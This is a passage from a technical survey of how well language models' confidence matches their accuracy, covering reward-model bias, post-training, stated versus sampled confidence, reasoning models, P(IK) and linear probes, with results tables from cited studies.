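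The reward model can also be biased. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often favour replies that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. If a reward model adds 0.3 points for "I'm certain", a language model can gain those points by saying so on every question, including the ones it gets wrong.

Leng and colleagues tested a remedy. They added confidence scores to the pairs of replies used to train the reward model, to teach it that high confidence should go with good replies. With Llama 3 8B, this lowered the ECE by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO. Because they changed the reward model, the improvement is good evidence that its bias contributes to overconfidence.

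These explanations apply to different kinds of confidence. A bias towards confident wording directly affects *stated* confidence, which Leng and colleagues studied. It doesn't easily explain why a model puts more probability on the letter (B) when the letter is its whole answer. Preference collapse can explain that, and also why sampled replies agree more. Both could affect the same assistant. Rewards for answers that a program can check bring similar problems, discussed in the section on training models to judge their own answers.

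### Is the information lost or only distorted?

If post-training only distorts a model's confidence, a formula can correct it, but no adjustment to the confidence can restore a lost distinction between reliable answers and guesses.

Post-training seems to preserve much of a model's information about whether its answers are correct. For example, the post-trained models that Xie and colleagues tested on TriviaQA were very poorly calibrated, but their confidence still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well.

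Some post-trained models also give fairly accurate confidences without any correction. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, tested GPT-4 on practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. To make it answer with a letter, they raised the score of every valid letter by the same amount, which leaves the ratios between the letters' probabilities unchanged. They used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence.

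GPT-4's most confident answers, with an average confidence of 0.96, were right 93% of the time, clearly better than its overall accuracy of 84% to 87%. For GPT-3.5, the earlier model behind ChatGPT, answers with a similar confidence were right only 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy was between 49% and 59%, depending on the exam and the prompt, so high confidence was almost useless for predicting whether an answer was correct.

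This result almost certainly describes the post-trained model. Nori and colleagues report it for "GPT-4", their name for the publicly released version, and call the base version "GPT-4-base", although they don't repeat the distinction where they give the calibration results. The result would be unsurprising from the base version, which OpenAI had found to be almost perfectly calibrated on MMLU.

The good result on medical questions doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. GPT-4 could have a gap of three points at a confidence of 0.96 and larger gaps at lower confidences, and the questions and prompts were different. Nori and colleagues suggest that calibration may improve with scale, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in more than size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of scale.

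In the same study, the base version was about 3–5 percentage points more accurate than the released one on the medical questions. On MMLU, the post-trained versions of the six open models were more accurate than the base versions. The loss of calibration is therefore not simply a tradeoff for higher accuracy.

A developer who has both versions of a model can use the base version to help calibrate the post-trained one. Luo and colleagues proposed *Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment* (DACA), which adjusts the post-trained model's confidence using the base model's as a guide. DACA doesn't require questions with known answers, which are often scarce in the fields where people most want reliable confidence.

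The method has to account for questions on which the two models choose different answers. If both choose Paris, they are either both right or both wrong, so the base model's confidence is a sensible target for the post-trained model. If the base model chooses Rome with a confidence of 0.4 and the post-trained model chooses Paris, the 0.4 is the base model's confidence in Rome, not Paris. If the post-trained model is right on half of such questions, lowering its confidence to 0.4 would make it underconfident.

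Even when the models agree, the target may be slightly too low, because agreement between two models is a sign that an answer is right. If a base model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7, it may be right on more than 70% of those that the other model also chooses.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also uses the base model as a reference. Its method adjusts confidence after training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The paper warns that better calibration may lead people to trust answers that are still wrong.

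When a method uses the base model to repair a post-trained model's calibration, its success doesn't always prove that the post-trained model has kept information about its own uncertainty. If the base model supplies only a temperature, the differences in confidence between answers must still come from the post-trained model. But a method that takes a separate confidence for every answer from the base model could work even if the post-trained model had lost this information.

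Some of the changes go beyond sharpening confidence. Changing the temperature doesn't change which option a model ranks first, so it can't account for the higher accuracy of the six post-trained models on MMLU. A single temperature also couldn't correct the calibration of the post-trained models that reasoned before answering in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, because they were underconfident on GSM8K, which would need a temperature below 1, and overconfident on harder problems, which would need one above 1.

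Recovery is also harder if researchers can see only the model's replies. If a model answers "Paris" in all 50 samples, its probability of saying Paris could be 0.99 or 0.9999. At $T = 2.5$, these would become about 0.86 and 0.98 in a choice between two answers, but researchers can't tell from 50 identical replies which probability to adjust. Sampling at a higher temperature would produce more variety, but it would also flatten the probabilities of every other token in the reply, including those that determine grammar and spelling.

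## Can a model state its confidence reliably in words or numbers?

The easiest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. In 2023, two groups tested this method on the assistants of the time, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than semantic confidence. Five assistants trained with RLHF answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA.

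Their basic prompt asks for the model's best guess and a probability between 0 and 1, with no other text. A variant asks for several guesses, each with its own probability, so a reply about the capital of Australia might look like this:

```
G1: Canberra
P1: 0.7
G2: Sydney
P2: 0.2
```

The guess with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. For comparison, the researchers estimated semantic confidence from ten samples per question. These are the ECEs on two of the datasets:

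| Model | TriviaQA, sampling | TriviaQA, one stated guess | TriviaQA, four stated guesses | SciQ, sampling | SciQ, one stated guess | SciQ, four stated guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
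| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Across the three datasets, one stated guess had a lower ECE than sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and four stated guesses had a lower ECE than sampling in 14. But every method was poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, with an ECE of 0.41 to 0.45 for sampling, 0.35 to 0.44 for one guess and 0.20 to 0.37 for four.

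Stated confidence was sometimes better and sometimes worse than sampling for deciding which answers to trust. Tian and colleagues ranked answers from most to least confident and averaged the accuracy as they accepted more of them. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 scored 0.950 with sampling and 0.937 with confidence stated for a single guess, while Claude 1 scored 0.915 and 0.839. On TruthfulQA, four of the five models did better with stated confidence.

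Asking for four guesses also seems to lower confidence more than it improves ranking. For GPT-4 on SciQ, it cut the ECE from 0.201 to 0.056, but the ranking score fell from 0.843 to 0.815. Tian and colleagues compare the method to a psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider reasons they might be wrong. A simpler explanation is that any probability the model gives to the alternatives leaves less for its top guess.

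For the two Claude models, the comparison was probably unfair to sampling. Tian and colleagues kept each company's default settings, and Claude's limited sampling to the most probable tokens that together held 70% of the probability. This removes rare replies, so the samples agree more often and semantic confidence rises.

### Widespread overconfidence

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, were much less positive about models' stated confidence. They asked five models to answer questions from eight datasets and state their confidence in each answer. The datasets covered arithmetic, common sense, dates, counting, law and ethics. The models mostly gave values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. Xiong and colleagues suggest the models may be imitating how people talk about confidence.

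| Model | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

GPT-4 was clearly the best of the five models, but even its confidence was only somewhat better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Better prompts lowered the ECE more than they raised the AUROC, partly because they made the answers more accurate. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. This gives a low ECE of 0.064, but the stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

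These results are compatible with Tian and colleagues' because a method can be better than sampling and still be badly overconfident. For example, in their data GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.35 on TruthfulQA when it stated one guess.

The groups also compared stated confidence with agreement between samples on different kinds of question. Xiong and colleagues tried both on GPT-3.5, using the prompt that asks for several guesses for one method and five samples with step-by-step reasoning for the other:

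| Questions | ECE, several stated guesses | ECE, agreement | AUROC, several stated guesses | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.196 | 0.063 | 0.585 | 0.927 |
| Dates | 0.261 | 0.170 | 0.742 | 0.668 |
| Professional law | 0.167 | 0.260 | 0.589 | 0.656 |
| Common-sense strategy | 0.140 | 0.233 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| Business ethics | 0.124 | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.790 |

Agreement between samples was better calibrated than stated confidence on mathematics and dates, but worse on the other three. A likely reason is that arithmetic slips tend to produce different wrong answers in different samples, while a model that has learned something false about the law may repeat it in every sample. Tian and colleagues tested only short-answer factual questions, where stated confidence has the advantage over agreement.

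Xiong and colleagues also tried weighting each sampled answer by its stated confidence. With GPT-4, this gave a better AUROC than plain agreement on five of six datasets, but only 0.41 on GSM8K, worse than chance. Both methods averaged 0.669 over the six datasets, so the combination is risky on unfamiliar tasks.

### Why the choice of answers changes the result

In the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, stated confidence looks far worse than P(True). These are the average ECEs of the six open models on MMLU:

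| How the researchers obtained confidence | Base models | Post-trained models, with chat template |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Tian and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 that stated confidence was better calibrated than P(True) on all three datasets, which seems to contradict this result. But they asked about the model's own best guess, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of a question's four options, three of which were wrong.

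This can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose a model's favourite option is right 75% of the time. One method gives the favourite a confidence of 0.98 and each other option 0.05. The other gives every option 0.85.

| Answers scored | ECE, method that distinguishes options | ECE, 0.85 for everything |
|---|---|---|
| The model's favourite only | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| All four options | 0.08 | 0.60 |

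The constant 0.85 does well on the favourites because it happens to be near their accuracy, but very badly on all four options because only a quarter of them are right.

The stated confidences in the MMLU test were high for wrong options. Only one of the four options can be right, so their confidences should add up to 100%. When the prompt presented the options as the model's own answers, the confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method.

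The different choice of answers probably explains most of the conflict, but the studies also differ in other ways. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used open models, several of them much smaller than GPT-4. They also scored every permitted reply, such as each percentage from 0 to 100, and took the one with the highest score, rather than letting the models write their confidence freely. They corrected each score for how likely the model was to give that reply without seeing the question.

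The test on best guesses is closer to ordinary use, because users usually see one answer. The test on all four options is more relevant to someone who asks a model to check a claim it didn't generate.

The base models also did much worse with stated percentages than with P(True). Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the number a person would write, which needn't match the model's chance of being right. Further training can teach models to state better numbers, as later sections discuss.

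### Does stated confidence depend on the answer?

If a model states the same confidence for every answer to a question, the number can at best describe how hard the question is. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, argue that this is a main cause of overconfidence. They sampled up to 30 answers per question from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the probability of every possible confidence rating after each answer. Then they compared the ratings for each pair of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

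$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac12 \sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12 (P + Q).$$

Here $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the probabilities of the rating $c$ after each of the two answers. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. On TriviaQA, MMLU and LogiQA, most divergences were close to 0, so Seo and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer.

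That conclusion may be too strong, because they count distributions as similar if the divergence is at most 0.1. Suppose a model gives the top rating to "Paris" with probability 0.9 and to "Rome" with probability 0.6, and otherwise gives the lowest rating. The divergence is only about 0.06 (0.09 with logarithms to base 2), even though the model is clearly more confident in Paris. Some of the sampled answers may also have been similar in meaning or equally plausible, in which case they should get similar ratings.

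The models' stated confidence did a poor job of separating correct answers from incorrect ones, which is stronger evidence that it carried little information. For these two models and Mistral 7B, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56 on all three datasets. Telling the models to consider their answer before rating it made little difference, and the AUROCs were then between 0.50 and 0.60.

Seo and colleagues then trained the models to rate right and wrong answers differently. They took TriviaQA questions that a model could answer correctly, paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model, and penalised the model if it didn't give the right one a clearly higher confidence. A further penalty pushed the two confidences to add up to 1. The results for Gemma 2 9B also improved on datasets outside the training:

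| Dataset | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.527 | 0.774 |
| MMLU | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.501 | 0.659 |
| LogiQA | 0.391 | 0.119 | 0.509 | 0.578 |

The improvement shows that the models could use the answer when rating it. But ignoring the answer may not have been the main problem, since ConfTuner, which simply trains on a version of the Brier score, gave Gemma even higher AUROCs (0.827, 0.757 and 0.714).

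Other research also finds that models accept an answer too readily. Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe a model that states 90% confidence that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confidence that he was born in 1990. They call this suggestibility and propose that an unsure model relies on whatever claim the prompt contains. Models can also be highly confident in conflicting answers they generate themselves. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes models that give one answer with 100% confidence and, in the next sample, a different answer with 95%.

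*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the models' inflated confidence to a small group of internal components. When the researchers replaced the model's answer with another, these components responded in much the same way whether or not the answer was correct. Adjusting only the ten most important ones greatly improved calibration, although the paper notes that they are just part of how a model estimates its confidence.

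A model may have useful information about its answer that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) favours this explanation for post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. It cites a finding by Miao and Ungar (2026) that a model's internal activations represent both calibration and stated confidence, but in directions at right angles, so a change along one doesn't affect the other.

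### Words, numbers and the wording of the request

Tian and colleagues tried two ways of turning phrases such as "likely" into numbers. One used a survey in which 123 people gave the probability they associated with each phrase. The other used the model's accuracy on separate questions where it had chosen that phrase.

| Model and dataset | ECE, numbers from the survey | ECE, numbers from measured accuracy |
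|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.166 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.148 | 0.028 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.306 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.241 | 0.082 |

Both columns use the same phrases, so the large improvement comes entirely from reinterpreting them. This reinterpretation requires questions with known answers, and an ordinary reader will still take "almost certain" at face value.

Tian and colleagues concluded that models express confidence at least as well in numbers as in words, but later results vary. The post-trained models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested had a lower average expected calibration error (ECE) with phrases than with percentages, though Llama 3.1 70B did better with percentages. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered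 in words and in 80% when it had to choose a number. When choosing a number, it nearly always picked 5, the top of the scale.

The way a model is asked for its confidence can also change the number it gives. For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, Tian and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.234 when the model gave its answer and confidence together, but 0.340 when they asked for the confidence in a second message. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or a percentage) and the term used ("probability", "confidence" or "certainty"). Larger models gave more consistent confidences across these prompts than smaller ones.

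Some models don't reliably produce a usable number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore reports how often a program could read the stated confidence, separately from how well calibrated it was. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, every main post-trained model in the study stated too much confidence, with accuracy between 16% and 29%. In the worst cases, a model wrote that it was highly confident even though its token probabilities were spread over several options, a sign that it was unsure.

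### Does reasoning first help?

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tried three versions of ordinary step-by-step reasoning with GPT-3.5 and found that none noticeably improved the calibration of its stated confidence on any dataset.

Newer *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, do better. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared such models with ordinary assistants built from the same or a similar base. All the models had to work out an answer, assess their confidence in it, and then choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1). On factual questions from TriviaQA and NonambigQA, where reasoning hardly affects accuracy, the results were:

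| Assistant → reasoning model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| GLM-4 32B → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B → EXAONE Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 |

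Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, even when accuracy fell. But the results they list for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to the last digit on every dataset, probably because of a copying error. Counting the duplicated results once leaves 27 of 30. The duplication also weakens the comparison between Qwen3 with thinking mode on and off, which would have been the cleanest.

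The three exceptions were all in AUROC on multiple-choice questions. According to Yoon and colleagues, the ordinary assistants usually stated 95% if the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% if they had to choose the closest one. This difference helps rank answers, but it comes from the question format, and both numbers were still too high.

To see how confidence changes during reasoning, the researchers stopped the models at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen answered "Cleisthenes" at every point, but its confidence fell while it considered Pericles and rose again once it ruled him out. On average, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they reasoned, while the ordinary assistants' calibration stayed about the same or got worse.

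The researchers then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked again:

| Reasoning shown to the model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and changes of mind | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
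| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and changes of mind from the model's reasoning harmed calibration most. The remaining text supported only the final answer, and the model became about as overconfident as it was with no reasoning. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning may fail to improve calibration because it too usually supports only one answer. The model's explicit assessments of its own confidence mattered much less.

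The model became more overconfident without phrases such as "maybe", but its AUROC rose. On TriviaQA, it then stated a confidence of either 95% or 65% almost every time, and its answers at 65% were usually wrong.

Ordinary assistants also improved when the prompt contained three examples of long, exploratory reasoning, so the benefit doesn't depend on special training. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Forcing reasoning models to continue after they had finished didn't reliably improve calibration further.

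Reasoning models still rarely stated a confidence below 55%, which is too high for many hard questions.

### Commercial models in 2026

The results from 2023 describe models that developers have since replaced. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, in September 2026. The researchers used 100 TriviaQA questions and dropped one because its answer was disputed. Each model gave an answer and a confidence together. In a second request, the researchers asked it for the probability that the answer was true, and in three more they repeated the original question to measure agreement among its answers.

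| Model and method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, stated with the answer | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash, stated in a second request | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash, agreement | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stated with the answer | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stated in a second request | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, agreement | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.790 |

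Meyer and colleagues call the second method P(True), but it uses a number that the model writes, not the token probability that Kadavath and colleagues measured.

The stated confidences separate right answers from wrong ones very well, but the AUROC figures are rough because DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight. With nine errors, moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 0.11. Both models also got over 90% of the questions right, so the test doesn't show how they behave on subjects they know poorly.

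Agreement among samples did worse partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

DeepSeek Flash was underconfident in the second request, where it stated 78% confidence on average although 91% of its answers were right. Meyer and colleagues repeated that request for the same answers, once in different words and once asking for the probability that the answer was *wrong*. The confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. It crossed 80% for 4% to 9% of the answers, so a system that passes answers below 80% to a person would treat those answers differently because of the prompt alone.

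Automatic grading alone would have made both models look more overconfident, because the grading program marked some correct answers wrong. The researchers checked the apparent errors by hand and found four correct answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5. One was "Hazell", where the answer key had "James Hazell". In a small test, seven mislabelled answers can affect the results as much as the real errors do.

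Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU, but they published only how its results changed when the prompt presented an answer as the user's instead of the model's own. Their figures therefore don't show how well calibrated GPT-5.2's stated confidence was overall.

For longer text, Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. They checked the claims against Wikipedia, which supported 83, contradicted five and didn't settle the other 12. The model's average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. A reader who checked nearly every claim with less than 90% confidence would still miss at least one of the contradicted claims.

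## Does calibration carry over to unfamiliar kinds of question?

Many of the good results so far come from familiar kinds of question. The solved examples in Kadavath and colleagues' prompts came from the test, and the fine-tuning that corrected Qwen3 4B's confidence used the same benchmarks as the evaluation. Ordinary users ask about many different subjects, so they need confidence that stays calibrated under *distribution shift*, a difference between the questions in the training data and the ones people ask later.

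### Training a model to predict its own success

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a prediction of the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. Unlike P(True), it is based on the question alone, without a proposed answer. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and checked them against the answer key. If 20 of the 30 were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The loss was cross-entropy, so the best prediction for that question is 2/3.

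The prediction comes from a *value head*, an extra output, separate from the next-token scores, that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the question into a single probability. The researchers trained the whole model along with the head. They also tried having the model write a percentage, but saw no major gains on new tasks in early experiments.

P(IK) measures the chance of answering correctly, which doesn't always reflect knowledge. If a model is asked for a composite (non-prime) number from 1 to 100 and picks a number in that range at random, it will be right 74% of the time.

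On TriviaQA questions held back from training, the 52B model's P(IK) was very well calibrated. The researchers then tested the model on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on TriviaQA, Lambada, arithmetic and writing Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
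|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

### Ranking can survive when calibration doesn't

The model trained only on trivia was better at ranking arithmetic questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly (0.928) than at ranking trivia questions (0.864). But its Brier score was worse on arithmetic than on trivia, and more than four times the score it could reach when its training data included arithmetic, because the probabilities it gave were wrong.

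This could happen if arithmetic questions share a feature that trivia questions lack, and that feature shifts every prediction in the same direction. As with the solved examples for P(True), a uniform shift in the odds changes the probabilities but not their order. Kadavath and colleagues did find that P(IK) was mostly underconfident on new tasks.

An error of this kind is easy to correct if some answers can be checked. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 8B to predict whether a reply is correct, using eight models' graded replies to MMLU questions. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.896, almost the same as the 0.895 of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the other predictor. They then fitted a curve from predicted to actual accuracy using 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded replies. This lowered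 the ECE to 0.031 and left the AUROC unchanged.

No such curve would have fixed the trivia-trained model's scores on Lambada, the missing-word task. The model gave a low P(IK) to nearly every item, including the many it got right, and its AUROC of 0.606 means the scores only weakly separated those items from the ones it got wrong. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every item 0.5.

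The errors don't always go in the same direction, either. On GSM8K, the trivia-trained model was mostly underconfident. Training on four tasks improved its calibration but made it overconfident. Raising P(IK) on unfamiliar questions to correct the first model's underconfidence would therefore have made the four-task model's calibration worse.

P(IK) also changed appropriately when the prompt included extra information, although the training data contained only questions without such information. The 52B model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Hints for GSM8K problems had a similar effect. P(IK) rose as the researchers revealed more of a correct solution. It still rose, but by less, for solutions that led to a wrong answer, and it fell when the hint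 belonged to a different problem.

### Stated confidence on new kinds of arithmetic

Lin and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to state its confidence on one kind of problem can also do so on another. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each training example contained a problem, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence, which was GPT-3's measured accuracy on problems of that type, such as sums with a certain number of digits. An easy problem of a hard type therefore got a low confidence even if GPT-3 answered it correctly.

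They tested the model on two other sets. "Multi-answer" has questions with several right answers, like the earlier one about prime numbers, and was easier for GPT-3 than the training problems. "Multiply-divide" was harder. They compared the model with three other methods: the probability of the answer's tokens, the probability of "True" after similar fine-tuning, and the same confidence for every answer, chosen to score best on the training problems.

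| Confidence | Multi-answer, Brier score | Multi-answer, ECE | Multiply-divide, Brier score | Multiply-divide, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| One constant for all answers | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

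Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence generalises reasonably well to both sets. The table supports this for Multi-answer, where stated confidence clearly had the best scores, although token probability was at a disadvantage because it is split between the right answers. On Multiply-divide, stated confidence had the worst ECE of the four and a Brier score no better than the constant's.

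The constant's scores imply that the problem sets differed in difficulty, with GPT-3 right about 26% of the time on the training problems, 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. Its stated confidence was too low on Multi-answer. On Multiply-divide it must have been too high for at least some answers, because the ECE was above 0.18, the most that underconfidence alone could produce at 18% accuracy. One explanation for both errors is that GPT-3's stated confidence stayed too close to the levels that were right for the training problems.

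Fine-tuning may not be necessary for this level of calibration. GPT-3 did almost as well when the prompt simply contained 50 examples with confidences.

### How far a newer predictor can travel

More recent studies often use *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations while the model itself stays unchanged. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a probe that works much like P(IK). They recorded the activations at the end of each TriviaQA question, before the model wrote anything, and averaged them separately for questions the model went on to get right ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). A new question with activations $h$ gets the score

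$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score is higher the further the activations lie in the direction of the questions the model got right. It isn't a probability, so the study tests only ranking.

The probe performed well when trained on 160 trivia questions, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on the full set of more than 48,000. It carried over to questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and who won Olympic medals. On GSM8K it was close to chance for all six models, regardless of how many trivia questions it was trained on.

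Cencerrado and colleagues interpret this as a divide between factual and arithmetic correctness, but it may instead be between questions a model can answer at once and those that take several steps. The probe did carry over to simple calculations such as "What is 5 plus 2?", where it beat the best alternative by 28 to 39 points of AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained model had shown the same contrast, scoring 0.928 on arithmetic and 0.624 on GSM8K. This explanation would also fit the theory of semantic calibration, in which a model can't predict its own answer before it has done the reasoning.

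Other studies also find that the distance between training and test questions matters. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes carry over reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, especially in mathematics, but not consistently from one domain to another. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports weaker results on unfamiliar data, where, with one exception, no probe did better than a simple baseline that requires no training. The section on training methods discusses whether confidence trained with rewards carries over.

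### Self-knowledge or a sense of what is hard?

A model may produce accurate P(IK) scores without any special insight into itself. Some questions are hard for every model, so a predictor that recognised them would do well without any information about the particular model it was predicting. The fine-tuning labels that Lin and colleagues used, for example, recorded only how often GPT-3 succeeded at each type of problem.

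Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a pair of 12B models, A and B, that had the same architecture but different pretraining data. They trained each model to predict P(IK), then examined the TriviaQA questions that only one model got right, 650 for A and 826 for B.

| Questions | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A was right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
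| Only B was right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

A's P(IK) was 5.5 points higher on the questions that only A could answer, and B's was 6.8 points higher on the questions that only B could answer. General difficulty can't explain this pattern, since the two models' predictions move in opposite directions. But the differences are small, and they needn't come from introspection. If A's pretraining data covered more history, for example, A could learn from its graded answers that it tends to get history questions right, and an outside observer could learn the same thing from those grades.

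A second experiment addressed this by giving both models the same grades to learn from. The researchers trained each model to predict A's success, and then trained each to predict B's:

| Model trained as the predictor | AUROC for A's success | AUROC for B's success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

B was better than A at predicting whether B's answers were correct, but A was no better than B at predicting whether A's were. B may have been a slightly better predictor in general, and each model may also have had a slight advantage on its own answers. The two effects would cancel for A's answers (first column) and add up for B's (second column), and the numbers fit if each effect is about 0.013. With only two models, the pattern could also be chance.

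Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU and found that neither model had an advantage in predicting its own correctness. When the predictors could see the replies, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the answers. When they saw only the questions, the two did about equally well. Llama was right about its own success 77.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for Qwen.

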